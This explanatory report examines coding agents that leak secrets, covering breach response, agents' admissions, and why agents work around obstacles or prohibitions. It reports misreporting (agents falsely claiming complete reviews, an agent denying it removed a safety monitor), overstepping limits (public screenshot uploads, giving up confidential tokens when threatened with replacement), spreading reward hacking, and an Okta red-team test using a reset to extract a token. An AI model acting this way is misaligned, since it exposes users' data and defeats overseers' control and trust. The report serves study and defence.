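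The agent could also have used the token to fetch records, which would then have gone to the model provider with the rest of the conversation. The provider may be an authorised recipient if its contract with the company covers such data. If the developer used a personal account, the company probably has no such contract, and the case for calling the transfer an unauthorised disclosure is much stronger.

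Article 33 of the GDPR gives the company 72 hours to notify the data protection authority after becoming aware of the breach. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national authorities, considers a company aware once it is reasonably certain that an incident has compromised personal data. The Board allows a short investigation to establish this. The company doesn't have to notify the authority if the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. If the risk is high, Article 34 generally requires the company to tell the affected people as well.

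Suppose the agent reads Dana's HR token at 10:00 on Monday. Dana notices at 15:00 and cancels the token at 15:20. At 9:00 on Tuesday, the security team finds that an unknown computer used the token at 13:10 on Monday to download the records of 400 employees. On the Board's reading, the company became aware on Tuesday morning, so it has until 9:00 on Friday to notify. If the log had contained only Dana's own tests, there would have been no access to the records to report.

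If the HR system keeps no log of who used the token, the company can't rule out that somebody read the records. It then has to judge the risk from other facts, such as how long the token worked and where the copies went. The case for notifying is weak if the token sat for an hour in a session file on an encrypted laptop, and much stronger if it passed through an unknown reseller and worked for three months.

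A provider that processes personal data for a customer has to tell the customer about a breach without undue delay, but only once it knows about the breach. According to Faisal, the three companies in the Dragos experiment learned of their breaches in November, about four months after the earliest one. During that time, a customer could have lost HR records through a theft at its provider without any deadline starting.

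### What to do after a leak

Rotation comes first because it makes every copy useless at once, including those the company will never find. It is also urgent, since the thief that hrbrmstr observed tried stolen AWS keys within ten seconds of taking them from decoy web servers. A thief will usually not get a password from a provider's log that quickly, but Dana can't tell whether this leak is an exception.

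Many companies are much slower to disable leaked credentials. In *What a security leader should tell the CEO about leaked credentials* (Zorz, 2026), GitGuardian's chief executive, Eric Fourrier, reports that more than 90% of the exposed credentials in the company's research still worked days after GitGuardian had notified the people associated with them. He says people who fear blame tend to delete the commit or make the project private, which hides the mistake but leaves the password working.

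Dana can cancel the HR token immediately, since only some old tests depend on it. The production password takes more care. The leaked password will work until the company cancels it, but if the company does so before giving the new one to every program that needs it, it may take its own service offline. If the database allows two valid logins at once, the team can create the second, move the programs over and then cancel the first.

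Next, the team should save a copy of the access logs for the systems the secrets opened, because systems often delete old entries automatically. It should then check the logs from the moment the agent read the secrets until they stopped working, looking for unfamiliar addresses, activity at unusual hours and large downloads. It should also look for new accounts and keys, which would let a thief keep access after the company cancels the original secret. The attackers in the Dragos experiment tried to create their own.

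Finding the copies can take longer. Searching for the full password would put it in the search tool's history, so searching for a short fragment is safer. Asking the coding agent to search would be worse, because every match would go back to the provider. The team should keep one copy of the session file in a restricted place, since it is the best record of what the agent read and where it sent the output. The team can then delete the other copies on the laptop, in comments and in build logs, and ask the monitoring vendor and the model provider to delete theirs.

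If the requests went through a router or a reseller, the team should also look for notices from those companies. Atlas Cloud, which resells MiniMax's models, advised customers who had used three of those models to treat any secret they had sent as already leaked, according to *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件*.

The company decides last whether to notify anyone, because that depends on what the logs contain, but it can't wait until it has found every copy. The 72 hours start when it becomes aware of a personal data breach, and they include nights and weekends. The GDPR allows it to send a first notice with the facts it has and add the rest later. Even if it decides that the risk is too low to notify anyone, it has to keep a written record of the breach, its effects and what it did in response.

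## Why did the agent admit the leak, and why do agents repeat such mistakes?

Udinmwen's headline presents "I leaked secrets" as a confession, and according to the article's description, agents "lack institutional memory and ignore past warnings". An agent can describe a mistake accurately and still repeat it the next morning, because the description depends on what is in the context window during that session, and almost none of that carries over to the next one.

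### What the admission draws on

A model generates sentences about its own conduct the same way it generates any other text. Once Dana's agent has run `env`, the context window contains Dana's request for a review, the command, and twelve lines of output that include a production password. The model can recognise the leak from this text, without a separate memory of running the command, just as a colleague could by reading only the session file.

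The agent's statement "I leaked secrets" is good evidence where the session file confirms it, but the tool call and its output establish the leak whether or not the agent mentions it. An admission can still help an investigator find the right moment in a long session, and it may prompt the developer to change the password the same afternoon.

*Phishing the agent* (Kirk and Daly, 2026) describes a similar case. Kirk and Daly work for Okta, which sells software for managing logins, and they tested OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people often control through chat apps. When a tester asked for a token that gave access to a test Gmail account, the agent posted it in a Telegram chat. Immediately afterward, it correctly warned that this was a security risk and that the user should revoke the token. Unlike Dana's agent, which couldn't see the password before printing it, the OpenClaw agent could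 tell what it was about to post because the request named the token.

An agent's admission is weak evidence of motive or remorse. People take confessions seriously partly because the person confessing usually has something to lose, but an agent can't be fired or prosecuted. If it says it was careless or sorry, nobody can check that against its tool calls. Such phrases are also common in the human writing that models learn from.

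An unprompted admission would be somewhat stronger evidence of a leak than one made in response to an accusation. Models tend to agree with a view the user has already expressed, so an agent accused of leaking passwords might say yes even if the values were harmless test data. TechRadar's headline and summaries don't include what came before the admission, though the session file presumably does.

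### A false denial at OpenAI

By contrast, an agent in a case that OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 removed a safety monitor during routine programming work and then told the user that it had not, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). OpenAI said it did not yet have a "satisfying explanation" for the behaviour.

Both agents' statements are plain first-person claims about a recent action, and a reader would need other evidence to tell which was true. An employer who suspects a leak can reasonably ask the agent whether it exposed any passwords, since an admission saves time, but a denial is little reason to stop looking.

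### How accurately agents report their own work

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents' final reports match their tool calls. The researchers gave twelve models five file-review tasks, including a security audit of a billing service. Each task's files fitted in every model's context window, and the prompts asked the agent to explain how it had scoped its review. The researchers counted a file as read if even one line unique to it had reached the model.

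The agents left at least one file completely unread in 774 of 1,140 runs. In 409 of those 774, the agent claimed a complete review. It didn't mention the gap in another 213, and it admitted that the review was incomplete in only 152 (19.6%). Every model misled the user in more than half of its incomplete runs, from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna. The tool calls that contradicted these reports were in the agent's context, so having the record available doesn't guarantee an accurate report.

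Agents that falsely claimed a complete review also did worse work, missing 58.2% of the defects the team had planted in the files, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. But the tasks were demanding, and the team says simpler sets of files didn't reliably produce false claims. Overstating a review is also different from concealing a leak, and the experiment didn't test how often agents admit to exposing a secret.

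Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward work that only looks finished, because a grader who sees only a convincing report can't tell whether the agent did what it describes. A report that admits a gap might even score lower. If so, training discourages admissions, which is a modest reason to think that false confessions are rarer than false claims of success.

Training can also encourage agents to admit mistakes. In 2025 OpenAI attributed its o3 model's false claims about its own actions to graders that rewarded attempts for looking successful. In response, it gave models impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. An agent trained this way could write "I leaked secrets" because similar sentences had earned rewards. But the remedy was far from complete, since the later GPT-5.6 models misled the user in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews.

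A different problem in ordinary use is that reports omit most of what the agent did. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) analysed 5,851 sessions that developers had recorded while working on their own projects. The median session had 59 actions, and the median closing report made four claims. On average, a report referred to about one action in eleven. A summary has to leave things out, but a developer who reads only the summary could easily miss a single `env` command among 59 actions, so a report that doesn't mention a leak is weak evidence that none occurred.

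Some of the claims had no support in the log. One agent reported that all tests had passed when it had searched the test files but never run them. Another reported creating a pull request, but its log contained no command that would have done so. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked by hand 99 claims that their automatic rules couldn't match to an action, and found support for 36% of them. The share for all claims is probably higher. They also found that when an agent departed from its plan, its report tended to resemble the plan more than the actions it took, though they note that this doesn't show intent.

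An agent's account of what it usually does is based on even less evidence, because its context window contains no record of its other sessions. *AgentHabit* (2026) compared 14 models' descriptions of their typical behaviour with what they did on everyday tasks. Each model answered 23 multiple-choice questions ten times, with the options reshuffled each time, and the answers only partly matched the observed behaviour. Dana would therefore learn little by asking the agent whether it normally reads entire configuration files, and past session files would be a better guide.

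### What a new session starts with

A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers set during training, and on the text in its context window. Using the model doesn't change the weights, so if Dana tells the agent on Monday not to read whole configuration files, the model is still the same on Tuesday. The provider might train a later model on Monday's session, if the contract allows it, but one remark among millions of conversations is unlikely to become a dependable rule.

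The contents of the context window don't last either. A new session starts with an empty conversation, so Monday's warning returns only if Dana resumes Monday's session. A warning can also disappear within a session, because many agents save space by replacing older parts of a long conversation with a summary.

The warning therefore has to be written somewhere the agent's program will load it. This is usually an instruction file, which is a text file of standing directions, such as the AGENTS.md that Codex loads at startup. Some agents also have a memory feature, which saves notes during one session for later ones. OpenClaw, for example, keeps long-term memory in files named memory.md and takes daily notes. A person can write an instruction file and check its wording, but a memory feature often relies on the agent to save the right note.

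### One warning over ten sessions

Suppose Dana's agent opens an entire settings file to find one address in the first of ten sessions. Dana writes, "Don't read whole configuration files. Look up the one setting you need." The agent apologises and follows the rule for the rest of the session, so Dana may well think the problem is solved. The table shows when the warning is in the context window after that, assuming the agent has no memory feature and nobody repeats the warning.

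| Session | Situation | Dana only types the warning | Dana also adds it to the project's AGENTS.md |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The agent reads the whole file and Dana objects | Present after Dana's message | Present after Dana's message |
| 2–6 | Dana starts new reviews in the same project | Absent | Present from the start |
| 7 | A colleague's agent works on the same project | Absent | Present, if Dana has shared the file |
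| 8 | Dana works on a different project | Absent | Absent |
| 9–10 | Dana returns to the first project | Absent | Present from the start |

The typed warning is available in one of the ten sessions, and the written one in nine. A personal instruction file for all of Dana's projects would also cover session 8, but not the colleague's session.

In the left-hand version, the agent could read whole files in all ten sessions without disobeying any instruction it had received. The session files would contain one warning followed by nine more broad reads. An administrator looking at a dashboard might reasonably describe this as ignoring past warnings. That would fit the ten sessions in TechRadar's page title, though the published wording doesn't establish that it happened this way.

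Dana's wording also doesn't cover `env`, because it mentions only files. A better rule would be that the agent never prints a group of settings when it needs only one, wherever they come from.

### Okta's reset test

One of Okta's tests shows what can happen when an agent loses its context. Kirk and Daly assumed that an attacker had taken over someone's Telegram account and could use it to give orders to that person's OpenClaw agent. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and had full access to the computer. The attacker asked it to retrieve a login token but not to show it in Telegram, because that would be a security risk. The agent praised this caution and agreed to display the token in a terminal window on the computer instead.

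The attacker then sent the command `/reset`, which restarted the agent and cleared the conversation. The token was still visible on the screen, but the agent no longer had any record of putting it there. The attacker told the agent to take a screenshot of the desktop and post it in Telegram, and the agent did so, giving the attacker the token.

The reset erased the conversation, which included the fact that the token was on the screen and presumably also the reason for keeping it out of Telegram. Without that context, a request for a screenshot looks harmless. The reset did not delete a standing instruction, since the agent had not been running for long and its memory files were empty.

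Kirk and Daly don't give a number of attempts or a comparison run without the reset, so their test doesn't measure the reset's effect. The agent might have sent the screenshot anyway. They report that agents built on Claude often noticed suspicious requests and stayed cautious for the rest of the chat, which makes it plausible that the reset mattered. A memory file would have been only a partial defence, since whoever controls the agent can edit or delete its memory.

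The reported leak involved no known attacker, but starting a new session removes context just as `/reset` does. If Dana's agent learns on Monday that a file contains production passwords, Tuesday's session starts without that information, and the agent again has only the file's likely-looking name to judge by.

### Warnings that are present but have no effect

An instruction file solves the problem of memory, but agents don't always follow it. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) compared the instruction files of 268 public code projects with 6,541 commits that agents made in them. Automatic checks could test 2,053 instructions against real commits. Mean compliance was 59.8%, and it varied by agent and by kind of instruction.

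The average doesn't show that agents followed some instructions every time and others never. In eight of Dana's ten sessions, the written warning is present from the start. If the average applied to each of those eight sessions independently, the agent would break the rule in about three. The split between instructions suggests that it would be more likely to break the rule in all eight or none. Part of the split may come from small samples, however, because an instruction that applies to only one commit can only score 0% or 100%. The study also covers only instructions whose effects are visible in a commit, and reading too much of a settings file usually leaves no trace there.

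*A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) comes closer to separating warnings agents never saw from warnings they saw and didn't follow. It tested whether four combinations of agent and model followed open-source projects' rules for AI contributions. Without a reminder, the agents opened the relevant policy file in only 12 of 347 runs. As *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) points out, that count excludes AGENTS.md, which loads automatically. A security policy in a project's documentation folder may therefore have no effect because the agent never opens it.

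The researchers then quoted the rule to the agents word for word to ensure it was in the context window. This improved compliance with a rule that required agents to disclose the use of AI, which reached 77% for Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6. It barely helped with a rule that prohibited the contribution altogether. Three of the four agents still never refused, and the fourth, Codex with GPT-5.5, refused in 10% of runs.

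The result is discouraging for Dana's warning, which also tells an agent what not to do, but the zeros probably overstate how often the warning would fail. An agent that refuses a contribution has to abandon the user's whole task. Dana's rule excludes only the easiest way of doing the task, so an agent that can finish the review by looking up one value has less reason to break it.

The wording of instructions can greatly affect what an agent does. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* cites an experiment by Xu and Wu in which Claude Code and Codex followed an out-of-date instruction file in about 90% of choices, even though the code contradicted it. Adding one sentence raised the share of choices that matched the code from 4.2% to 91.4%. Rearranging the file seems to do much less. McMillan varied the structure of instruction files over 1,650 sessions with Claude Code and detected no difference in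 how well the agent complied. Xu and Wu's result also shows a danger in old instruction files, since one that still names a settings file the team has moved could send the agent looking for a file that is no longer there.

### Forgotten or ignored

An investigator can often tell whether the agent forgot the warning or ignored it by checking whether the warning was in the context window before the agent read the settings. If it was absent, the agent had effectively forgotten it. If it was in a document that the agent never opened, the company had written the warning down but not delivered it to the agent. "Ignored" fits only if the text was present and the agent made the broad read anyway, and even then the investigator can see from the log that the instruction had no effect, but not why. Some programs may not copy loaded instructions into the session file, in which case the investigator also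 needs the version of the instruction file from that day.

TechRadar's description combines forgetting a warning with ignoring it, although an agent can't ignore a warning it doesn't remember. Forgetting is the more likely explanation for the reported case, because an agent typically doesn't retain a correction made in conversation unless the developer writes it down. The evidence for this is thin, since it isn't clear from the headline and summaries whether the company had an instruction file. If it had none, adding one would be an easy improvement. If the warning was already loaded in all ten sessions, repeating it would probably help little, and the company would need a rule that software enforces.

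## Why do agents find a way around what is missing or forbidden?

Even when software enforces a rule, an agent may find another way to reach the blocked result. Udinmwen's headline ends with "others got around corporate protections", but the headline and summaries give no further details of this second NordLayer case, including what the employer had asked these agents to do, what blocked them, or what they did instead. The plural "others" suggests several agents, though perhaps all at one company.

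An agent said to have "got around" a protection may have been refused and then looked for another way to do the same thing, or it may never have encountered the protection. Suppose a company uses a browser extension to stop staff from uploading customer records to chatbots. A coding agent that opens the same records from the command line will still send them to a model provider, but it hasn't evaded anything, because the extension works only in the browser. An investigator can normally tell which happened from the session file, which would include any refusal and whatever the agent tried next.

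Agents have exceeded their permissions in better-documented cases. Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* reported in August 2026 that agents built on the two companies' models took unauthorised actions online during a UK safety evaluation. This makes the claim in TechRadar's headline plausible, though it has no details to support it.

### Obstacles and prohibitions

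An obstacle is something missing that nobody meant to withhold, such as a file absent from one developer's copy of a project or a feature a tool lacks. A prohibition is someone's decision that the agent may not do something, whether stated in an instruction or enforced by software. The missing configuration file in the password leak was apparently an obstacle. The "corporate protections" were presumably prohibitions, since a company chooses to install them.

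Users often want an agent to get past an obstacle. If Dana's agent can't find the settings file and takes the server's address from the project's documentation instead, Dana will probably be pleased. But an agent that gets around a prohibition overrides the person who imposed it, even if it does no harm.

An agent often has only an error message to go on, and the same message can come from either cause. These four examples are invented.

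| Message | Possible obstacle | Possible prohibition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| File not found | The team keeps the file out of the shared code | An administrator removed it from all laptops |
| Permission denied | Somebody copied the file under the wrong account | Only the operations team may read it |
| Connection timed out | The server is down | A firewall blocks this laptop |
| Command not found | Nobody has installed the program | The company allows only approved programs |

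Programmers often get a "permission denied" error when nobody meant to block them, and the usual advice is to change the file's permissions and try again. A model trained on that advice could easily treat a deliberate restriction as another fault to fix.

A workaround for one obstacle can also violate a separate prohibition. Nobody had forbidden Dana's agent to look for a server address, but the company would certainly have objected to it sending a production password to a model provider. The company may never have written that rule down, because a human reviewer wouldn't have needed to be told. The largest documented case of agents working around a missing feature followed the same pattern.

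### PixelLeak

When developers change how a program looks, they often add before-and-after screenshots to the merge request for reviewers. GitHub lets people upload these images in a web browser, but it offered no equivalent on the command line, where coding agents work. *PixelLeak*, a September 2026 study by the security company Glow, found that agents got around this by putting the screenshots in public repositories, which anyone can open.

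Glow found more than 13,000 internal images in over 900 repositories, posted by developers at more than 300 organisations. The average was about 43 images per organisation, but agents at one software vendor uploaded more than a thousand screenshots and recordings. Glow doesn't name the organisations, but says they include one of the world's largest technology companies, a leading AI lab and a Fortune 500 travel company.

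Some of the images exposed other companies' data. At a manufacturer with over 100,000 employees, a developer asked an agent to check a fix to an internal billing screen. The agent created a public repository in the developer's personal GitHub account and posted screenshots containing a utility company's billing records. The screenshots were still online when Glow contacted the manufacturer. At a financial services firm, the images included the internal treasury console and a withdrawal screen for a named institutional client.

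In 93% of cases, the images were in a repository under an employee's own username. An agent on a laptop usually works with the developer's GitHub login, so it can create a repository in a personal account as easily as the developer can. A security team that checks only the company's GitHub organisation will not see that repository. Secret scanners don't help much either, because they read text and these were images.

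Developers at roughly a third of the affected organisations used gitshot, a small open-source program that uploads images for reviewers. In several large companies, the agent itself found gitshot and began using it. Over 100 public accounts leaked internal work through gitshot, including those of four employees at one payments company.

The software vendor's case also shows that a workaround can outlast the session that produced it. Agents there began publishing screenshots in early July. Within a week, more than a dozen had saved the method as a skill, a set of written instructions an agent can load for a particular kind of task, and were using it on every development ticket. The skill brought the mistake back each time, whereas Dana's spoken correction is lost at the end of a session unless somebody writes it down.

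Glow then reproduced the behaviour in its laboratory. A developer working on a version of Minesweeper asked Claude Code, running Opus 5, to change the colour of the header and provide screenshots. The agent worked out that GitHub would not display images from the project's private repository in the description of a pull request, so it created a new public repository and put two screenshots there.

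In its written reasoning, the agent presented the public repository as the only way to satisfy two requirements, "reviewers see the images" and "nothing but index.html in the repo". The second was apparently a restriction on which files the project could contain, and the agent went to some trouble to respect it. It didn't mention that the project's privacy setting implied another restriction, that outsiders should not see the work. The agent could have met both requirements without the public repository by saving the pictures on the laptop and asking the developer to upload them through the browser, which would have taken a minute.

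A single laboratory run can't establish how often agents do this. Glow's count of 13,000 images is larger, but it may include the work of humans, or of agents whose users had told them to publish. Although Glow attributes every case it investigated to a developer's request to an agent, people can run gitshot themselves, and an agent using a developer's login leaves much the same traces on GitHub as the developer would. The examples from the manufacturer and the software vendor are therefore more convincing than the total.

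### AE Studio's forum experiment

As far as the agent's published reasoning indicates, nobody in Glow's laboratory had told it to keep the screenshots private. AE Studio, a software company that also does AI safety research, tested what agents do when they are explicitly told to keep information private. *Исследование показало, как ИИ-агенты раскрывают секреты под давлением других ботов* (2026), by the Ukrainian news outlet 24 Канал, describes the experiment based on TechRadar's report.

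The researchers asked nine coding agents to repair a broken service that calculated prices. Each agent also held an access token, and the researchers told it plainly that the token was confidential and must not be disclosed. The agents could use a forum with 24 other bots. The forum had the solution, but to get it, an agent had to hand over the token and run an installation script.

| Condition | Agents that gave up the token | Agents that ran the script |
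| --- | --- | --- |
| Forum that offered the solution (181 runs) | 15% | 24% |
| Ordinary forum | 2% | 0% |

The difference between the rows suggests that the offer of help was the main cause of this behavior, and that access to a forum alone was nearly harmless. The agents also ran the script more often than they gave up the token. 24 Канал mentions an explicit rule about the token but none about the script, so the difference is consistent with clear prohibitions having some effect. Even so, roughly one agent in seven broke the token rule, which was hard to misunderstand.

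AE Studio also told some agents that this was their last attempt and that another model would replace them if they failed. Of the agents threatened this way, 34% ran the script, compared with 19% of those that weren't. Udinmwen (2026) calls this a doubling in *I would imagine this being a problem not only for secret keys*, but the increase was closer to 80%.

The models differed widely in how often they leaked the token. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol didn't leak it in any of its 50 trials, so its true leak rate under those conditions is probably below about 6%. Two cheaper models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM-5.3, accounted for a large share of the leaks. Whatever causes this behaviour doesn't affect all current agents equally, so a company's choice of model matters.

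Most agents that broke the rule didn't volunteer it. Of the 43 that gave up the token, eight told the user unprompted, and the others confirmed it only when asked. Agents mentioned 15 of 117 script runs unprompted and admitted 109 after a direct question. These totals don't match the percentages, since 15% of 181 runs is about 27 and 24% is about 43. They probably include runs from other conditions, so the pattern is more reliable than the exact counts. Asking clearly helped in this experiment, but the OpenAI agent that removed a safety monitor falsely denied doing so.

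*Got a Secret?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and Pahwa, 2026) provides some independent support for the idea that contact with other agents matters. The researchers simulated a month of activity on a social platform with thousands of agents and found more privacy violations in longer social interactions than in single exchanges. But Dana's agent had no other agents to talk to, and as far as anyone knows, neither did the one in the November report. AE Studio's results are most relevant to that case as evidence that an agent under pressure to finish will sometimes give up a secret it was told to protect.

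### Training that rewards finished work

Developers commonly train coding models by having them attempt many tasks, scoring the results automatically, and adjusting the weights to make the actions that led to high scores more likely. Smyth and colleagues suggested that this training could reward reports that only look complete. The same training could also reward improvisation.

Suppose a model meets a missing file in 100 training exercises. No user is present, so stopping to ask earns no reward. The model finishes 70 exercises by searching the computer broadly, and in 20 of those it also prints a password. The grader doesn't check for that, so it counts all 70 as successes. Training then makes broad searches more common, although nobody intended to reward exposing passwords. These numbers are invented, but the problem arises whenever a grader checks only the result and not how the model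 reached it.

If this explanation is right, agents should cut corners more when the permitted way of finishing doesn't work. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) puts agents in that situation. They have to write a small function, such as one that identifies leap years, according to a written specification. Their work is accepted only if it passes every test, and they may not change the tests. But one test contradicts the specification, for instance by requiring 1900 to be a leap year when the specification excludes it. An agent can't satisfy both honestly, so it has to cheat or fail.

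The instructions also tell the agent that this is its fourth attempt and that the team lead criticised the first three. In an earlier study by Ozer and Nti, this kind of repeated failure was the only form of pressure that increased cheating. That result and the effect of AE Studio's replacement threat both fit the training explanation reasonably well. The result is also relevant to the missing file, because an agent that has looked in three places without success is in a similar position, even if nobody has criticised it.

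The evidence is indirect, though, because these experiments changed what the agents read. Nobody retrained a model with a different grader to see whether it improvised less. The training explanation also has to account for GPT-6.1 Sol, which presumably had plenty of practice at finishing tasks but still kept the token. Evidently, training can teach a model restraint as well as persistence.

### Unclear permission

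Another explanation is that agents improvise because they can't tell what their users would allow. Glow's laboratory run fits this well, since the agent followed the stated restriction but overlooked the unstated one. The agent in the password leak may have been in the same position if its instructions didn't cover environment variables.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) tests a subtler case, in which the written rule is clear but the surrounding evidence suggests that nobody enforces it. (Reward hacking means getting a good score from a check without doing the work the check should measure.) The study used teams of coding agents whose instructions all forbade cheating on tests. Agents seldom cheated when they worked alone, but once the team's record contained a single cheat that the system had accepted, cheating spread through the team.

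A warning from an honest agent reduced the cheating, but most agents still cheated after a warning if the earlier cheat had been accepted into the record. The researchers argue that an automatic check in effect set the group's norm when it let a faulty solution through. They give more weight to this experimental evidence than to the agents' written reasoning, and the same caution applies to the reasoning Glow published.

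But permission can't explain all the results, since most agents also copied a cheat that the record labelled as rejected. A teammate's cheat provides working code as well as a signal about what the system tolerates, so some agents may have used the method because it was available.

Mawer (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?*, cites a Harvard preprint, almost certainly the same study, as finding that 94% of agents cheat after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Mawer got a very different result after planting an approved test hack in a code repository and running Claude Code on it 200 times. No run copied or removed the hack. If the runs were independent, the true rate of copying in that setup is probably below 1.5%.

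Both results can be right. Mawer tested one agent in one repository, and concludes that cheating spreads through a team's rules for accepting work rather than through the code itself. At Glow's software vendor, the screenshots went to reviewers on ticket after ticket, and the agents had a skill that instructed them to continue. That is much closer to an accepted practice than a strange line in an old file is. In the password leak, earlier broad reads would then matter most if the agent had some record that they worked and nobody objected. An agent starting a new session usually has no such record.

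Unclear permission doesn't explain AE Studio's token leaks well, because those agents knew the token was confidential. It explains PixelLeak much better. It may also explain the password leak, but that depends on instructions that aren't described in TechRadar's headline or summaries.

### No instruction to stop

A rule against disclosing a token leaves open what an agent should do if it can't finish its task without disclosing it. People usually know to report the problem and wait. An agent may be instructed to complete the task and protect the token, with no indication that an unfinished task is acceptable.

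OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) contains the most direct evidence. In two of OpenAI's tests, the new models were more likely than the earlier GPT-6 Astra to omit obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, from what they reported. OpenAI added instructions to Codex that substantially reduced these omissions.

This finding concerns what agents report. An agent that doesn't mention a missing file may have skipped the step that needed it rather than improvised. Either way, the user loses the chance to supply the file or call off the search. Mentioning the missing settings file in the final report would have been too late to help Dana, but if the agent had mentioned it before doing anything else, Dana could have pasted in the address and the agent would have had no reason to run `env`.

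The effect of the added instructions suggests that agents stay silent about obstacles partly by default, and that developers can change this with a few sentences. That is more encouraging than the earlier finding about bans on AI contributions. But an agent can report an obstacle and still finish the task, while an instruction to stop at a missing file requires it to leave the task unfinished. OpenAI's result therefore doesn't guarantee that such an instruction would work as well.

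The same models also took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's simulated workplace tasks. A new model can therefore behave better while reporting less, and an employer who judges it by only one of these measures could be misled.

More than one of these three explanations probably applies to the password leak. Training could incline an agent to continue, unclear permission could make a broad read look acceptable, and without an instruction to stop, nothing would interrupt it.

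### The case for ordinary misconfiguration

Yann LeCun, one of the best-known AI researchers, thinks this kind of analysis misses the real fault. He was commenting on a series of incidents in which OpenAI's agents acted outside their intended limits. *I'm the AGI that's wiping out humanity. Here's how* (Moon, 2026), a partly fictional blog post, quotes him telling *Fortune* that the incidents were "totally preventable" and that the agents were doing what people had asked of them in sandboxes that were "leaky and horribly designed". In one incident, which OpenAI confirmed in July 2026, its models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking abilities with some of their usual refusals reduced. That incident also inspired AE Studio's experiment.

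PixelLeak gives this view considerable support. Somebody had allowed agents to create public repositories from laptops that held confidential work. *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (Markovic, 2026) quotes Glow's advice that most agents "can be configured not to work unattended" and that security teams should control that setting. An agent without permission to create public repositories could have come up with the same plan but could not have carried it out. Likewise, Dana's agent could not have printed a production password that was not on the laptop.

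Agents can also do damage without anything like a motive. In a discussion published by AIhub (2026), the computer scientist Tom Dietterich called such agents rogue "in some sense", but compared them to an ordinary program that damages someone's files before anyone can stop it. McDaniel sorts the risks from agents into categories that security teams already use for staff: accidental, negligent and collusive insiders. On the available evidence, the password leak would count as accidental. An agent that trades a token for a stranger's help looks more like a colluding employee.

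However, misconfiguration explains only why a workaround succeeds, not why an agent tries it. All of AE Studio's agents had a token they could give away, and most didn't. LeCun's description also fits the agent in Glow's laboratory, which did roughly what its user had asked, much better than it fits the agents that gave away AE Studio's token against the researchers' explicit instructions. A company that treats both cases as configuration errors will probably fix the right settings, but it will have no reason to prefer a model that doesn't give the token away.

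Human engineers improvise too. Somebody wrote gitshot, which suggests that people had also grown tired of GitHub's lack of an upload feature. Many experienced programmers have copied a password into a chat to help a colleague meet a deadline, and people may have written some of the repositories that Glow found.

An engineer at the manufacturer would probably have hesitated before publishing a customer's billing records, though, because most people know without being told that such records are private. Human shortcuts also tend to spread slowly, since each colleague has to hear about the method and may object to it. At the software vendor, over a dozen agents had adopted a shortcut within a week. However, an employer can correct a skill file once for all the agents that load it, which is rarely possible with a habit among engineers. Glow and AE Studio did not give people the tasks they gave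 agents, so we can only guess how many engineers would have given up the token on their last attempt.

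## How often do coding agents leak secrets?

None of the large published counts measures how often agents leak secrets in the way TechRadar reported in November. In that kind of leak, a secret enters an agent's session and may never reach a repository (the store of a project's code and its history). Researchers mostly count secrets in public code, because anyone can search it. Measuring session leaks would require a large, representative sample of session files, which are on private laptops and in the databases of monitoring companies such as NordLayer.

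The existing figures measure related leaks and use different denominators, such as commits, settings files or software packages, so nobody can average them or convert them into a rate per session.

### Secrets in public commits

The largest count is in GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026). GitGuardian found 28.65 million new secrets in 1.94 billion commits to public GitHub projects in 2025, a record total and 34% more than in 2024. But the number of commits grew by about 43%, so the number of secrets per 1,000 commits fell slightly, from roughly 15.7 to 14.8.

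GitGuardian also looked at one coding agent, Claude Code, and identified its commits by a line naming Claude as co-author. It reports a leak rate of 3.2% for these commits, compared with a baseline of 1.5%.

Accounts differ on what the 1.5% covers. An AI-generated summary on the OECD's page *AI Coding Assistants Drive Surge in Secret Leaks on GitHub* compares Claude Code with "human developers", but GitGuardian's blog post on its report describes the baseline as "across all public GitHub commits", which includes Claude Code's own. The arithmetic supports GitGuardian's description, since 28.65 million secrets divided by 1.94 billion commits is 1.48%. It also suggests that the "rate" is the number of secrets per 100 commits. The share of commits with at least one secret would be lower, because one commit can contain several.

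Including Claude Code's commits in the baseline makes almost no difference. They were only 0.4% of the total, and leaving them out lowers the baseline from 1.48% to 1.47%.

The 3.2% figure is hard to reconcile with GitGuardian's monthly figures, which do compare Claude Code with human-only commits. Claude Code's rate peaked in August at 31 secrets per 1,000 commits, about 2.4 times the human rate, and fell to 13 by December, about the same as the human rate. A yearly average can't be higher than the worst month, yet 3.2% is 32 per 1,000. December also had 2.16 million of the year's roughly 7.8 million Claude Code commits, so even if every other month had been as bad as August, the average would have been only about 26 per 1,000. GitGuardian presumably counted the two sets of figures differently, but it doesn't explain how.

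### Did the agent cause the difference?

The gap in 2025 doesn't show that Claude Code made developers leak more. Suppose a student uses Claude Code to build a first chatbot, while an experienced engineer corrects a typo in an established program by hand. Only the chatbot needs keys, for a model, a database and perhaps a search service. The student is also less likely to know that keys don't belong in code. If enough cases were like these, there would be a gap even if the agent had no effect.

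GitGuardian doesn't adjust for developers' experience or type of project. Both could matter, because it found that the number of active public developers grew by a third in 2025 and the number of leaked secrets for AI services grew by 81%.

Commit size probably explains another part of the gap. From April onward, Claude Code's commits averaged about twice as many lines as the others. If that held in August, 2.4 times as many secrets per commit works out to only about 1.2 times as many per line. By the end of the year, both commit sizes and leak rates had evened out.

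Developers can also remove the co-author line, so that commits they wrote with an agent count as human. If agents do leak more, this makes the gap look smaller than it is.

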